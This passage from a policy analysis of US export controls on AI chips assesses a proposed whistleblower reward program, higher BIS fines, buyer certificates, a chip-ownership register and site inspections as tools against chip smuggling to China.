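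Kean's attempt to attach the whistleblower program to the NDAA seems to have failed. In July the House Rules Committee listed the amendments that members could offer on the floor, and the list includes a counter-drone proposal from Kean but not the whistleblower program. Some natural allies have also put other bills first. American Compass, a conservative think tank whose analysts have recommended whistleblower rewards, joined two other groups in a letter to House leaders about export controls, which Semafor reported asked for the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts. Negotiators could still add the whistleblower bill to the final defense text. If they don't, supporters will have to start again unless the House passes the Senate's version before this Congress ends in early January.

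### What a tip would be worth

The $120 million order through Malaysia involved a broker, a rented data center and people to move about 300 servers. Any of the people involved might have noticed that the servers were moved out soon after the inspectors left. A whistleblower's award would have been between $24 million and $72 million if BIS had collected the maximum fine of $240 million, and roughly $3 million to $10 million if it had collected only 14 percent of the maximum, as it did from Seagate. Other cases could produce awards of similar size. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that had each made deals worth more than $100 million.

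These sums depend on somebody paying the fine. The buyer in Malaysia was a shell company, and if it had no assets, BIS would have collected nothing and the informant would have received nothing.

An informant in such a case would help more by showing that the supplier knew where the servers were going. BIS reportedly hesitates to fine companies without such evidence, which employees are well placed to provide. An employee might have, for example, an email in which a sales manager tells colleagues to stop asking about the customer. The program could therefore be most useful inside American server makers and distributors, which can pay fines and can't easily disappear.

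But the employees most likely to see such an email may not qualify for an award. The Senate bill generally bars awards for information obtained through certain compliance, auditing and accounting roles. People in those roles could still claim one 120 days after telling a supervisor or the company's legal or compliance chief, but the servers could be running in China by then. Another exception applies when a report is needed to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". That test suits fraud better than smuggling, because a seller may make a profit from smuggling and the harm is to national security.

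Seizing the servers would not necessarily earn the informant an award either. The Senate text lists forfeitures among the results the program should reward, but its award formula counts only fines. If agents intercepted all 300 servers and nobody paid a fine, the informant would receive no award, even though the tip had kept 2,400 H100s out of China.

The program would have suited the Huawei case much better. Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, from TSMC, enough for more than a million of its Ascend 910C processors. TSMC can afford a large fine and has a strong interest in keeping its American business. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) cites a Reuters report that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. A fine of $1 billion would allow an award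 of $100 million to $300 million. Grunewald, who works at IAPS and co-wrote the 2025 paper on chip smuggling, estimates that an insider could have earned more than $150 million by reporting when TSMC had made only half the chips.

TechInsights, an outside research firm, made the discovery when it took apart a Huawei processor and found that TSMC appeared to have manufactured it. TSMC then alerted US authorities, but it had already shipped millions of chips. TechInsights could not have claimed an award under the Senate bill, which pays only individuals, though one of its employees might have tried to claim one.

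### The SEC's record

The sponsors modeled the bill on a whistleblower program that Congress created in 2010 at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. By June 2025 the program had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. Since each award is 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, Grunewald calculates that their tips had helped the SEC obtain between $7 billion and $22 billion. The SEC might have obtained some of that money without the tips, by discovering the violations itself.

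One of the program's largest cases shows how it works when the violator can pay. The brokerage Merrill Lynch used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. Insiders reported it, and in 2016 the firm admitted wrongdoing and paid $415 million. In 2018, three anonymous whistleblowers shared $83 million, 20 percent of the settlement.

Grunewald reports that studies have linked the program to less fraud in companies' financial reports, less insider trading and stronger compliance programs. But both he and IAPS say its effect on lawbreaking is understudied, and neither says how large the improvements were.

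Those results are most likely to carry over to big American sellers of AI chips and servers. Like Merrill Lynch, they employ many people in the United States, keep detailed records and have a business to protect. The results are less likely to carry over to a reseller in Malaysia with six employees and a rented office. Grunewald calls violators without a US presence the hardest concern to assess. Fining them may require help from a foreign government with other priorities, and small resellers may be unable to pay a fine that matches the size of the diversion. He replies that many of the companies involved are large and American, and that foreign ones often depend on US customers, suppliers or banks.

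The chip bill would do less to protect witnesses abroad. People overseas are evidently willing to contact an American agency, since the SEC has received reports from more than 130 countries. But the bill's protection against retaliation depends on US district courts, and it provides for subpoenas only within the United States. A freight clerk fired by a Malaysian company would have little hope of getting the job back that way, and someone inside China could face much worse than losing a job.

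An anonymous tip led to the arrests in Singapore's $390 million server case in early 2025, without this program in place. IAPS takes this as evidence that insiders are willing to report smuggling, though the informant could also have been a competitor. The case shows that one good tip can expose a very large deal, but a single case can't show how many more people would come forward if they were paid.

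The Singapore informant might also have received nothing under the Senate bill. A conviction or fine in a Singaporean court would not count, so an award would have required BIS to collect its own fine. Kean's version allows awards for related cases, but only those that US government bodies bring.

### The Treasury's program and private lawsuits

People who report chip smuggling can already receive a reward in some cases. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that combats money laundering, has had a whistleblower program since 2020. Congress expanded it in 2022 to cover sanctions violations. BIS encourages informants to use it because smugglers may also launder money or deal with people under sanctions.

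FinCEN can pay only after the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a civil penalty from BIS alone does not count. If BIS fined a distributor $50 million for ignoring warning signs and neither department brought a case, the employee who exposed the distributor would get nothing from FinCEN. The program also excludes smuggling without a clear link to money laundering or sanctions. IAPS adds that BIS could publicize its own rewards more effectively, since it already works with exporters, distributors and freight companies.

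Grunewald suggests that Congress could also let informants file qui tam lawsuits over export violations, either in place of the BIS program or alongside it. In a qui tam lawsuit, a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money recovered. The False Claims Act of 1863 allows such suits over fraud against the government, and they produced about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered under that law in 2022.

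The main attraction of letting informants sue is that they would not have to wait for BIS. They could sue even if the agency was too busy to investigate or had put the case on hold, as Commerce reportedly did with Megaspeed. But a private plaintiff would find it no easier than BIS to collect from a shell company with no assets, and a badly timed lawsuit could alert suspects that someone had informed on them.

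The legal basis is also uncertain. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that qui tam suits were unconstitutional. The US government asked an appeals court to overturn the decision, and the appeal was still pending in June 2025.

### False reports and bypassed managers

Large rewards could tempt employees to exaggerate. To discourage this, the Senate bill allows an award only if the informant submits the information under penalty of perjury. Commerce could also ban people who repeatedly submit reports that aren't credible. An honest company might still spend months answering questions about a false tip, and the threat of a perjury charge would do little to deter someone in another country. But false tips should rarely earn an award, because BIS would have to find a violation and collect a fine before it owed anyone money.

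Employers also worry that staff will go straight to BIS when a manager could have stopped the shipment sooner. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, has said its members let employees report illegal diversion anonymously within the company. The SEC's experience is fairly reassuring. In fiscal 2021, three-quarters of its whistleblowers had first tried to report the problem internally. The SEC encourages this by rewarding people who do so, and it can pay them even if the company then reports itself.

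The Senate bill is weaker than Kean's version on this point because it offers no award for information that Commerce already has from another source. An employee who alerted a manager could therefore lose the award if the company reported the violation to BIS first. Kean's version makes an exception for an informant who was the original source.

The Senate text may also leave some employees unprotected. It bans retaliation against a "whistleblower", defined as someone who provides information to Commerce. A company that fired an employee for complaining internally, before the employee had contacted the government, might not be breaking that rule. Kean's version explicitly protects people who have reported only to their employer. Without these two changes, a cautious employee would have good reason to contact BIS before talking to a manager.

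Some critics fear that people will stage violations to collect rewards. Grunewald replies that the conspirators would lose money, because a $10 million fine would produce an award of only $1 million to $3 million. An employee could profit by leading an unsuspecting employer into a violation, but he found no example of this in other successful whistleblower programs.

Delay seems a more realistic problem. Maximum fines rise with the value of the goods, so an employee who notices one illegal shipment could earn more by waiting for nine more. If each shipment led to the same fine, 10 percent of ten fines would be more than three times 30 percent of one. The Senate bill makes timeliness a factor in setting awards, but that can't fully offset the gain from waiting. The risk that a colleague will report first may do more to encourage prompt reporting. The bill also covers fines for attempted violations,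 so an informant could still earn an award if BIS stopped the shipment in time.

### Incentives and workload at BIS

An agency that can spend the fines it collects has a reason to seek more of them, deserved or not. The Senate bill would let BIS spend the fund on any export enforcement once it had paid all outstanding awards. IAPS recommends limiting the fund to awards and the program's basic costs, which would remove most of that incentive. The Senate bill's year-end transfer to the Treasury would at least prevent BIS from building up a large reserve. Kean's version would let the fund keep $100 million, more than the enforcement unit's entire budget in fiscal 2025.

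The fund may have too little money at first. IAPS expects the program to grow quickly over one or two years by drawing on the penalties BIS already collects, a median of $29 million a year since fiscal 2011. But under the text the Senate passed, ordinary penalties would not go into the fund. BIS would have to cover the program's costs from its regular budget until it collected a fine in a case based on a tip, and a major case can take years.

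In the meantime, BIS agents, who already struggle to follow up their leads, would have more to do. IAPS argues that whistleblowers would provide better leads, with documents and context that agents would otherwise have to find, and that BIS is hiring more people to pursue them. That is plausible for tips from insiders, since a list of serial numbers and a delivery address could save an agent weeks of work. But BIS would also have to read the poor tips, and it would have only 60 days to assess each one.

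The bill sets no penalty for missing that deadline, so an overstretched agency might let reports pile up. Grunewald warns that slow decisions have made other whistleblower programs less effective, because few people will risk a career for a reward that may take ten years to arrive. The program would probably need a larger BIS budget, at least in its first years, although he presents it as a way to strengthen enforcement without one.

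## Would higher penalties deter smugglers?

Bills in both houses of Congress would double the largest civil fine BIS can impose for an illegal shipment of AI chips. That would give large American suppliers, which BIS can force to pay, more reason to check their customers. It would do little to deter foreign middlemen, who can often avoid paying even the current fines. They have more to fear from losing the chips or going to prison.

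### What the law allows now

ECRA's heaviest penalties apply only to people who break the rules willfully, which broadly means knowing that their conduct is illegal. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, they face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The same limits apply to people who attempt a violation, conspire to commit one or help someone else commit one. A $1 million fine would be less than 1 percent of the value of an order like the $120 million one through Malaysia. Forfeiture is a much larger financial threat, because a convicted smuggler must also give up the proceeds, the chips and any property used in the crime.

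BIS can impose civil fines without proving that a company knew about a violation. The statute sets the maximum for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Peters told Congress in February 2026 that the fixed amount, which is adjusted for inflation, had reached about $374,000. AI chip sales are usually large enough that twice the transaction value is the higher limit. At the price in the Malaysian order, a server with eight H100s costs $400,000, so the maximum fine for selling one is $800,000.

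Some of the other sanctions could hurt a company more than a fine. BIS can revoke the company's licenses and ban it from exporting controlled goods. After a criminal conviction, the ban can last ten years and extend to people and companies linked to the offender by ownership or control, which makes it harder for the offender to continue under a new name. BIS can also put foreign buyers on the Entity List. Torres notes that these listings and export bans can take effect relatively quickly, whereas BIS must offer a company a hearing before imposing a civil fine. Such sanctions could end the whole business of a cloud company that depends on American chips, though a shell company has little business to lose.

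### When a company "knows"

In practice, BIS reportedly hesitates to impose civil fines without proof of knowledge. Knowledge can also affect the size of the fine, because the law allows BIS to consider a violator's culpability. Some offenses require knowledge. For example, it is illegal to store, transport or finance controlled goods while knowing that someone has broken the export rules or is about to. That could cover a freight company or a warehouse owner who never exported anything.

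The export rules count "an awareness of a high probability" as knowledge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement*. In mid-2025, BIS fined the California chip supplier Alpha and Omega Semiconductor $4.25 million over exports to Huawei, and faulted it for having reason to know that a violation would occur. A former BIS agent told Export Compliance Daily that large companies with sophisticated compliance programs tended to understand this standard better than small ones.

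The Senate investigations subcommittee's staff wanted BIS to go further and bring "knowing" charges against companies that ignore warning signs. The supplier in the Malaysian order sold 300 servers to a company with no history and asked no questions. Under the staff's approach, it would be a poor defense for the supplier to say that none of its employees had thought diversion likely.

This would correct an incentive for companies not to ask questions. If BIS brings "knowing" charges only when it can show what a company's staff suspected, each question a compliance officer asks can produce evidence against the company. Under the staff's approach, failing to ask would be risky too. BIS could adopt this approach without waiting for Congress to raise the maximum fine, although a company might argue in court that carelessness is different from awareness. Criminal cases would still require proof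 that the violation was willful.

### The proposed increases

The Trump administration promised heavier fines in March 2025, when Lutnick said companies should expect a "dramatic increase", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025). BIS could make much of that increase under existing law, because its fines can fall far below the maximum, as Seagate's did. Lutnick also wanted trade deals to include commitments from trading partners on export controls. If those commitments led to more arrests and seizures abroad, they could affect foreign middlemen more than a higher fine would.

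In February 2026, Peters asked Congress to raise ECRA's maximum penalties, but he did not propose a new figure. He argued that the existing maximums were too low to deter violators or make companies take compliance seriously. He contrasted both of ECRA's limits, the fixed amount and the one based on the transaction's value, with the law on arms exports, which allows a penalty of about $1.2 million per illegal transaction. Raising ECRA's fixed amount to that level would make no difference for a large chip order, because ECRA already allows a penalty of twice the order's value, which is far more.

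Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, had already introduced the ECRA Penalty Increase Act in October 2025. It would raise the fixed amount to $1.2 million and the other limit from two to four times the transaction's value. His office presents the increase as a way to restore deterrence with penalties that hurt (*Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 on April 22, 2026, according to the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us (*To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*).

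In June, Senators John Kennedy, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a matching bill, the U.S. Senate's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026). For AI chips, the higher multiple matters much more than the $1.2 million, which would set the maximum only for transactions worth less than $300,000, less than the price of one server. The fixed amount could matter more for offenses such as failing to keep records, which may involve no sale on which to base the fine.

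The U.S. Senate text covers only violations committed after the bill becomes law. If BIS finds that past sales to Megaspeed were illegal, the current maximum penalties will still apply to those sales.

A separate bill from Representatives Ryan Mackenzie and Joaquin Castro would give the government ten years, instead of five, to bring civil and criminal cases (Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie, *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Peters supports the change, which would match the limit Congress set for most sanctions violations in 2024. The longer limit would raise the chance of punishment without changing the size of the fine. Under the five-year limit, the government normally has until December 2028 to bring a case over a sale made in December 2023, which isn't long if investigators have to trace the chips through several shell companies.

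Neither proposal is among the three export control measures Faisal lists for the defense bill, so both face the same early January deadline as the whistleblower bill.

### When does smuggling stop paying?

A simple calculation shows who would respond to a larger fine. Suppose a smuggler's profit is a share *m* of the shipment's value. If BIS catches the smuggler, the profit is lost and BIS collects a share *c* of the maximum fine, which is twice the shipment's value. Smuggling then loses money on average if:

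chance of being caught > m ÷ (m + 2c)

At a profit margin of 20 percent, the Malaysian order would earn $24 million. If BIS could collect the whole $240 million fine, smugglers would lose money on average once BIS caught more than about 9 percent of such orders, or one in 11. If it could collect only a twentieth of the fine, or $12 million, it would have to catch more than two in three to make smuggling unprofitable.

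Doubling the maximum fine adds deterrence only if the violator can pay more than the current maximum. The table shows the chance of being caught at which smuggling becomes unprofitable, again assuming a 20 percent margin.

| Who is caught | Fine of up to twice the value | Fine of up to four times the value |
|---|---|---|
| A company that pays the maximum | 9% | 5% |
| A company that pays 14% of the maximum, as Seagate did | 42% | 26% |
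| A middleman with assets worth a tenth of the shipment | 67% | 67% |
| A shell company with no assets | 100% | 100% |

The middleman's figure stays the same because someone with $12 million can't pay more than that, whether the fine is $240 million or $480 million.

The 20 percent margin is an assumption, but it may be roughly right, because Grunewald and Fist cite reports that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States. If the margin were 50 percent, the 9 percent figure would rise to 20 percent and the 67 percent figure to 83 percent.

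It is hard to say how likely smugglers are to be caught now. If all of the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 had moved in orders of 2,400, there would have been about 58 orders. BIS would have had to catch six of them to pass the 9 percent threshold and 39 to pass the 67 percent one. The administration says six investigations have led to charges, though a single investigation can cover many orders. Catching six large orders a year seems achievable for a bigger BIS, but catching 39 does not, at least with its present methods.

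Seizing the chips could deter middlemen at a much lower rate of detection. With a 20 percent margin, the smugglers in the Malaysian order would have paid $96 million for servers that they sold for $120 million. If they lost the servers before the buyer paid, one seizure would cancel the profit from four successful orders. Smuggling would become unprofitable if the authorities seized more than one order in five, even without fines. Smugglers could protect themselves by demanding payment in advance, but then the buyer in China would bear the loss and might become more cautious.

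The calculation also leaves out prison. A broker who abandons a shell company to avoid a fine can still be imprisoned. The threat of prison is greatest for people who live in the United States or in a country willing to arrest them, and it may discourage others from traveling to those places. The penalty bills would not change this threat, because they raise only civil fines.

### What the record fines suggest

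Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Much of that research concerns prison sentences for ordinary crimes, so it may not apply fully to companies weighing a fine against a profit. By the calculation above, doubling the fine for a company that can pay has about the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught, and doesn't require hiring more staff.

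BIS's largest fines are mixed evidence on whether it needs higher maximums. The best argument for them is the Applied Materials settlement, where BIS imposed the legal maximum of $252 million. The proposed law would have allowed about $504 million. But the limit did not constrain BIS in the Seagate case, where it imposed $300 million and could legally have sought about seven times as much. A higher maximum might still have given BIS more leverage in the negotiations.

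Fines vary widely even among companies that BIS can reach. In Peters's list of recent cases, Cadence Design Systems received a $95 million penalty because it had exported to Entity List companies. Exyte Management, which had not stopped listed companies from getting goods through transfers inside a country, received one of only $1.5 million. A $1.5 million fine would hardly change the finances of a business selling AI servers by the hundred.

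The Seagate fine, the largest BIS had imposed in a case it brought alone, evidently didn't stop chip smuggling. In 2023, reporters were mostly finding sales of tens of AI chips at a time. Later reports, which came after the fine, described brokers selling hundreds or thousands. This is weak evidence against heavy fines, because demand for AI chips was also rising fast and Seagate sold hard drives. But larger sales are what one would expect if smugglers thought BIS would never collect a fine from them.

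There is better evidence that very large penalties influence established companies. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion* reports that even after the US government began seriously enforcing its law against bribing foreign officials, bribery did not become a central concern for company boards until Siemens, the German engineering group, agreed to pay $1.6 billion in 2008. Companies then invested heavily in compliance. This is a practitioner's account, not a controlled study, but it suggests that the size of a penalty can matter once companies believe the law will be enforced.

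A comparable penalty for TSMC might get every chip company's attention. But in February 2026, more than a year after the discovery that TSMC's chips had reached Huawei, House subcommittee chairman Bill Huizenga said Congress was still waiting to learn what the penalty would be. In *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, he called the violation the worst export control violation in American history. Raising the maximum fine won't deter companies much if the government takes years to punish a violation of that size.

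### The case against heavier fines

Heavier fines could make companies too cautious. Because BIS can fine a seller that didn't know about a diversion, even an honest distributor has to consider the risk that a customer is lying. If the distributor earns 5 percent on each sale, then by the same calculation an order stops being worthwhile once the chance of a diversion that leads to the maximum fine exceeds 2.4 percent. If the maximum fine were four times the value of the sale, that threshold would fall to 1.2 percent. The distributor could reduce the risk by checking each buyer carefully, but it might find it cheaper to stop selling to new customers in Malaysia.

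Small companies are especially likely to react this way, since they have fewer staff to vet buyers and may not understand what BIS expects. According to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, a think tank analysis from September 2026, the government has slowed its training and outreach while penalties have risen. Clear guidance on which checks are enough would let distributors keep selling to honest buyers without risking a fine of unpredictable size.

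Another worry is that companies will stop reporting their own violations. BIS encourages such reports, but they carry risks. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance* explains that BIS assigns an agent and a lawyer to reports of potentially more serious violations, and the Justice Department adds a lawyer in the most serious cases. For less serious violations, BIS may settle without a fine if the company agrees to measures such as staff training.

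Higher maximum fines won't necessarily discourage disclosure if BIS keeps reducing fines for companies that come forward. If BIS halves the fine, for example, a company that wants to minimize its expected fine should report a violation when it thinks BIS has more than a 50 percent chance of finding out anyway. Doubling the maximum doesn't change that threshold, because it doubles the fine whether or not the company reports. Higher maximums are more likely to discourage a company that even the reduced fine would bankrupt, since it may decide that it has nothing to lose by staying silent. BIS could lower that risk by promising larger reductions for prompt reports, especially ones that arrive while it can still recover the chips.

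## Should buyers have to certify and prove where the chips are used?

Because fines, even of four times the sale price, don't bring smuggled chips back, some proposals would act before delivery by requiring buyers to sign an end-user certificate stating who will operate the chips and where. Smugglers will readily sign one, so it does little good unless someone tracks where the chips go next, visits the data center or looks into the customer. BIS has tightened some of these checks since May 2026, but a patient smuggler could still get around them.

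### What the buyer signs

The standard American form is the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. The company receiving the goods and the company paying for them both sign it. They describe the goods, the recipient's business and the intended use, and promise not to resell or re-export the goods unless US rules allow it. For most licensed sales to China worth more than $50,000, the exporter also needs a statement from the Chinese commerce ministry.

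An exporter generally has to collect this paperwork only when it applies for a license. The supplier in the $120 million Malaysian order didn't need a license, so it didn't need a certificate either. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, closes part of this gap by requiring companies to get a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, or to transfer them to a new user there. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

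Smugglers can also route chips through countries that the rule does not cover. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If every foreign buyer had to sign a certificate, whether or not the sale required a license, that company would have had to name the building where it planned to run the chips.

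A mandatory certificate for AI chips could add five items to the standard form.

| What the buyer would certify | How someone could check it | How a smuggler might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The real owner of the company | Company registers, bank records | Pay someone to pose as the owner |
| The data center's address | Electricity contract, site visit | Rent a building for a few weeks |
| The chips' serial numbers | Compare the seller's list with the machines on site | Copy the labels onto other machines |
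| No resale or move without permission | Return visits | Close the company after the sale |
| Consent to inspection | Arrive at short notice | Delay the inspectors at the door |

The smugglers in the Malaysian order could have used their shell company and rented data center to complete this form. But they would have had to commit to one address and one list of serial numbers, and an inspector could have returned a month later to check the chips against that list.

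BIS already requires more of some buyers in China. Under its January 2026 rule on licensed chip sales there, importers must vet their own customers and prevent barred ones from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026).

### A register of chips abroad

A certificate records the buyer's plans on the day of the sale. To track what happens afterward, Grunewald and Fist proposed in June 2025 that owners notify BIS within a month when more than 100 controlled items change hands or move to a new address abroad. BIS would keep the reports in a database. They based their draft rule on an existing one for thermal imaging cameras and argue that BIS could adopt it with its current powers and budget.

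The company that owned the items before the transfer would have to report the transfer to BIS, sending any purchase order and a spreadsheet with each item's serial number, its new owner, the operator of the building it was going to and the dates of the move. The company would also have to state whether it had declared any of the items lost. Moving servers between two buildings owned by the same company would count as a transfer. Leasing servers to someone else would not count as a change of ownership, but moving the leased servers would count as a change of location.

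BIS can learn from a license application what the parties plan to do with a shipment. With the register, it could also follow the shipment through later sales and moves, and compare records from companies that don't know about each other. Suppose three distributors each sell 110 servers to a different shell company, and all 330 go to the same warehouse near a port. Each distributor would see only one plausible order, but BIS would see that all three went to the same address. US customs data often can't reveal this pattern, because manufacturers assemble many servers in Asia and ship them directly to customers there.

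The register could also help BIS trace chips that turn up in China. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, many with photographs. If an investigator got a serial number from a seller, BIS could look up the last company that reported owning the chip.

The draft would need some changes. It counts items under export code 4A090, which covers products that contain the chips. If a server with eight chips is one item, an owner could move 100 servers, or 800 chips, every three months without reporting anything. The draft also omits related codes. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) lists 3A090, which covers the chips themselves, and a group of ".z" codes for other products that contain them. BIS could solve both problems by counting chips under all of these codes.

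Even a report filed on time could arrive too late to stop a shipment. Under the draft text, owners would have until the end of the following month to report, so a report on servers sold on March 1 would be due on April 30. A ship can get from Malaysia to China in much less time.

Smugglers won't report their own shipments to China, but the distributor that sold them the servers might, because it could be fined for staying silent. BIS would then have a name, an address and a list of serial numbers that should be there. Someone would still have to use this information, which under the draft would arrive as emailed spreadsheets at an agency with outdated computer systems. The claim that BIS needs no extra money for this therefore seems optimistic.

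### Inspections in person

BIS visits some buyers before it approves a license and others after delivery. It generally chooses them by risk, looking for sensitive goods, unfamiliar buyers or unusual shipping routes, and also follows up on tips. Until November 2026, it usually had no license applications to help it choose among AI chip buyers in Malaysia or Singapore. Its few officers in Asia (six in mid-2025) also had to check every other kind of controlled product.

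American officers can't inspect a building in another country without the company's consent and, usually, the host government's cooperation, which is why Singaporean police accompanied them to Megaspeed. China allows visits only under an agreement that gives its commerce ministry a role in arranging them. BIS announced a policy in October 2022 for cases where a government prevents a check. It waits 60 days before moving to put the company on a watch list and another 60 before moving to put it on the Entity List, which gives a smuggler enough time to empty a data center.

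The November rule puts more pressure on host governments. BIS warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export rules. These threats might persuade Malaysia to admit inspectors quickly, but they could also make its officials less willing to reveal problems that might lead to penalties.

An announced visit gives a smuggler time to prepare. An inspector would have trouble telling that a data center was rented for only a month, or that servers running normally would be shipped out days later. The smuggler may not need to fake a business at all. Grunewald and Fist describe a second method, in which a real cloud company keeps some of its chips and sends the rest to China. They assume such a company could divert at least 40 percent of its chips. If it diverted too many, suppliers might notice that it rarely asked for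 maintenance, used little electricity or had few customers.

An inspector can detect this kind of diversion by checking serial numbers chosen at random from the seller's list. If a share *f* of the servers is missing and the inspector asks to see *n* of them, then:

chance of finding a gap ≈ 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If half the servers are gone, an inspector who asks for five has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If a tenth are gone, the inspector would need to ask for 22 to have a 90 percent chance. Reading the numbers electronically from running machines would make copied labels less useful. Past electricity bills are also hard to stage for a visit. At full load, the 300 servers in the Malaysian order would use more than two million kilowatt-hours a month, before cooling.

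Random return visits would make it riskier to move the servers out after the first inspection. If each site had a 10 percent chance of an unannounced visit every month, a smuggler who had to appear compliant for a year would have a 72 percent chance of receiving at least one. If the 140,000 chips in the 2024 estimate had gone through 58 sites of 2,400 chips each, inspecting those sites at that rate would take about 70 visits a year.

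But BIS wouldn't know which 58 sites to visit. If there were ten honest data centers for each dishonest one, it would need to make about 770 visits a year, more than half the number of end-user checks it made worldwide for all goods in fiscal 2024. BIS could make fewer visits if it used a register to pick the riskiest sites. Short-notice visits would also require advance consent from both the buyer and the building's operator, which may have other tenants to protect.

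Grunewald and Fist doubt that manual inspections can keep up, because smugglers can easily fool inspectors and combine many small orders once the chips are in China. They would rather have the chips confirm their location remotely.

### Which companies count as Chinese?

Inspectors can find out where a server is, but the rules also depend on who owns the company running it. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirms that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in Malaysia, for example. The same applies if the headquarters or parent is in Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

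The requirement dates from November 2023, but by 2026 exporters were unsure whether it still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule incorporated it in January 2025, and the Trump administration set that rule aside in May. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, writes that this left companies wondering whether BIS had suspended the older requirement too. BIS took a year to confirm in writing that it had not suspended it. An exporter accused of selling to a Chinese subsidiary during that year could plausibly argue that it had misunderstood the rules.

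Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate beneficial owners, the people who really own it. This takes more work than checking an address and may still be inconclusive. The guidance does not specify what share of ownership makes one company the parent of another, or address a Singaporean company that belongs to a Chinese citizen and has no corporate parent. A Chinese customer could also control a company without owning any of it, for example by lending it the money for its servers. The November rule goes further by directing sellers to look for direct or indirect "ownership or control" by persons in China.

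In September 2025, BIS used a fixed ownership threshold in another rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed organizations. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* explains that an exporter that can't determine the ownership share must resolve the doubt or get a license. This gives sellers a clear test and removes the advantage of not knowing who owns a buyer. But smugglers can stay under the threshold by arranging for a listed company to hold 49 percent. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until January 10, 2027.

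Under the May guidance, "bona fide" data center operators that otherwise followed the rules could, until further notice, keep using and servicing chips they already had. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, notes that BIS did not define the term, which could cover several kinds of companies in the industry. Without a definition, it is hard to know whether a company that hid its Chinese parent would lose this permission.

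### Can sellers see past their distributors?

For most of 2026, sellers of finished AI chips had mainly advice on how to carry out these ownership checks. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips* describes BIS guidance that lists warning signs of diversion and recommends checks on customers. A seller that ignored the recommendations did not break a rule just by doing so, but it might have more trouble defending itself later.

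Some in Congress wanted binding checks on the factories that make the chips. In August, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, asked the administration to enforce the foundry rule that Warren had raised in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Enforcing it could prevent a repeat of the Huawei case, but it would not have affected the Malaysian order, because those chips were Nvidia's own and the false customer appeared much later.

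The November rule requires "robust due diligence" from chip exporters and data centers as well as foundries, as part of new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies. The duty can continue after the sale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator may need a license if it later starts supplying a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, even if it took no part in the original purchase. But whether the exporter itself needs a license depends on what it knows at the time of the sale, so exporters still have some reason not to learn too much.

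Huang's defense that Nvidia could not answer for its customers' customers is partly true. Nvidia sells to server makers, which sell to distributors, which sell to resellers. Grunewald and Fist think most diversion happens after a distributor has sold the chips. A distributor may also refuse to name its customers for fear that Nvidia will start selling to them directly.

Nvidia could make better records a condition of sale. It has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, so few distributors could do without it as a supplier. The Semiconductor Industry Association reports that some chip companies, which it does not name, already audit distributors' sales data, verify customers' addresses and prohibit resale in their contracts. Grunewald and Fist want Nvidia and other exporters to give BIS confidential plans for such checks, and BIS to verify that the exporters carry them out.

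They also argue that Nvidia would lose few sales under strict checks, because demand is strong enough for it to sell the same chips to more trustworthy buyers. That argument is weaker for a small distributor in Malaysia, which can't easily sell to a data center in Texas instead if it rejects a customer.

Sellers can reasonably ask the government for help, since it may know things about a buyer that they don't. In Megaspeed's case, it is still unclear how much the government shared with Nvidia. *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the department told the company.

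### What a signature is worth

A certificate alone would probably deter few smugglers, because someone prepared to form a shell company and rent a data center will not hesitate to sign one more false document. Certificates could make matters worse if sellers stopped asking questions once they had one, since a seller holding a signed promise can claim that the buyer deceived it. To prevent this, BIS could make clear that a certificate protects a seller only if the seller has checked what it can, such as the address and the electricity contract.

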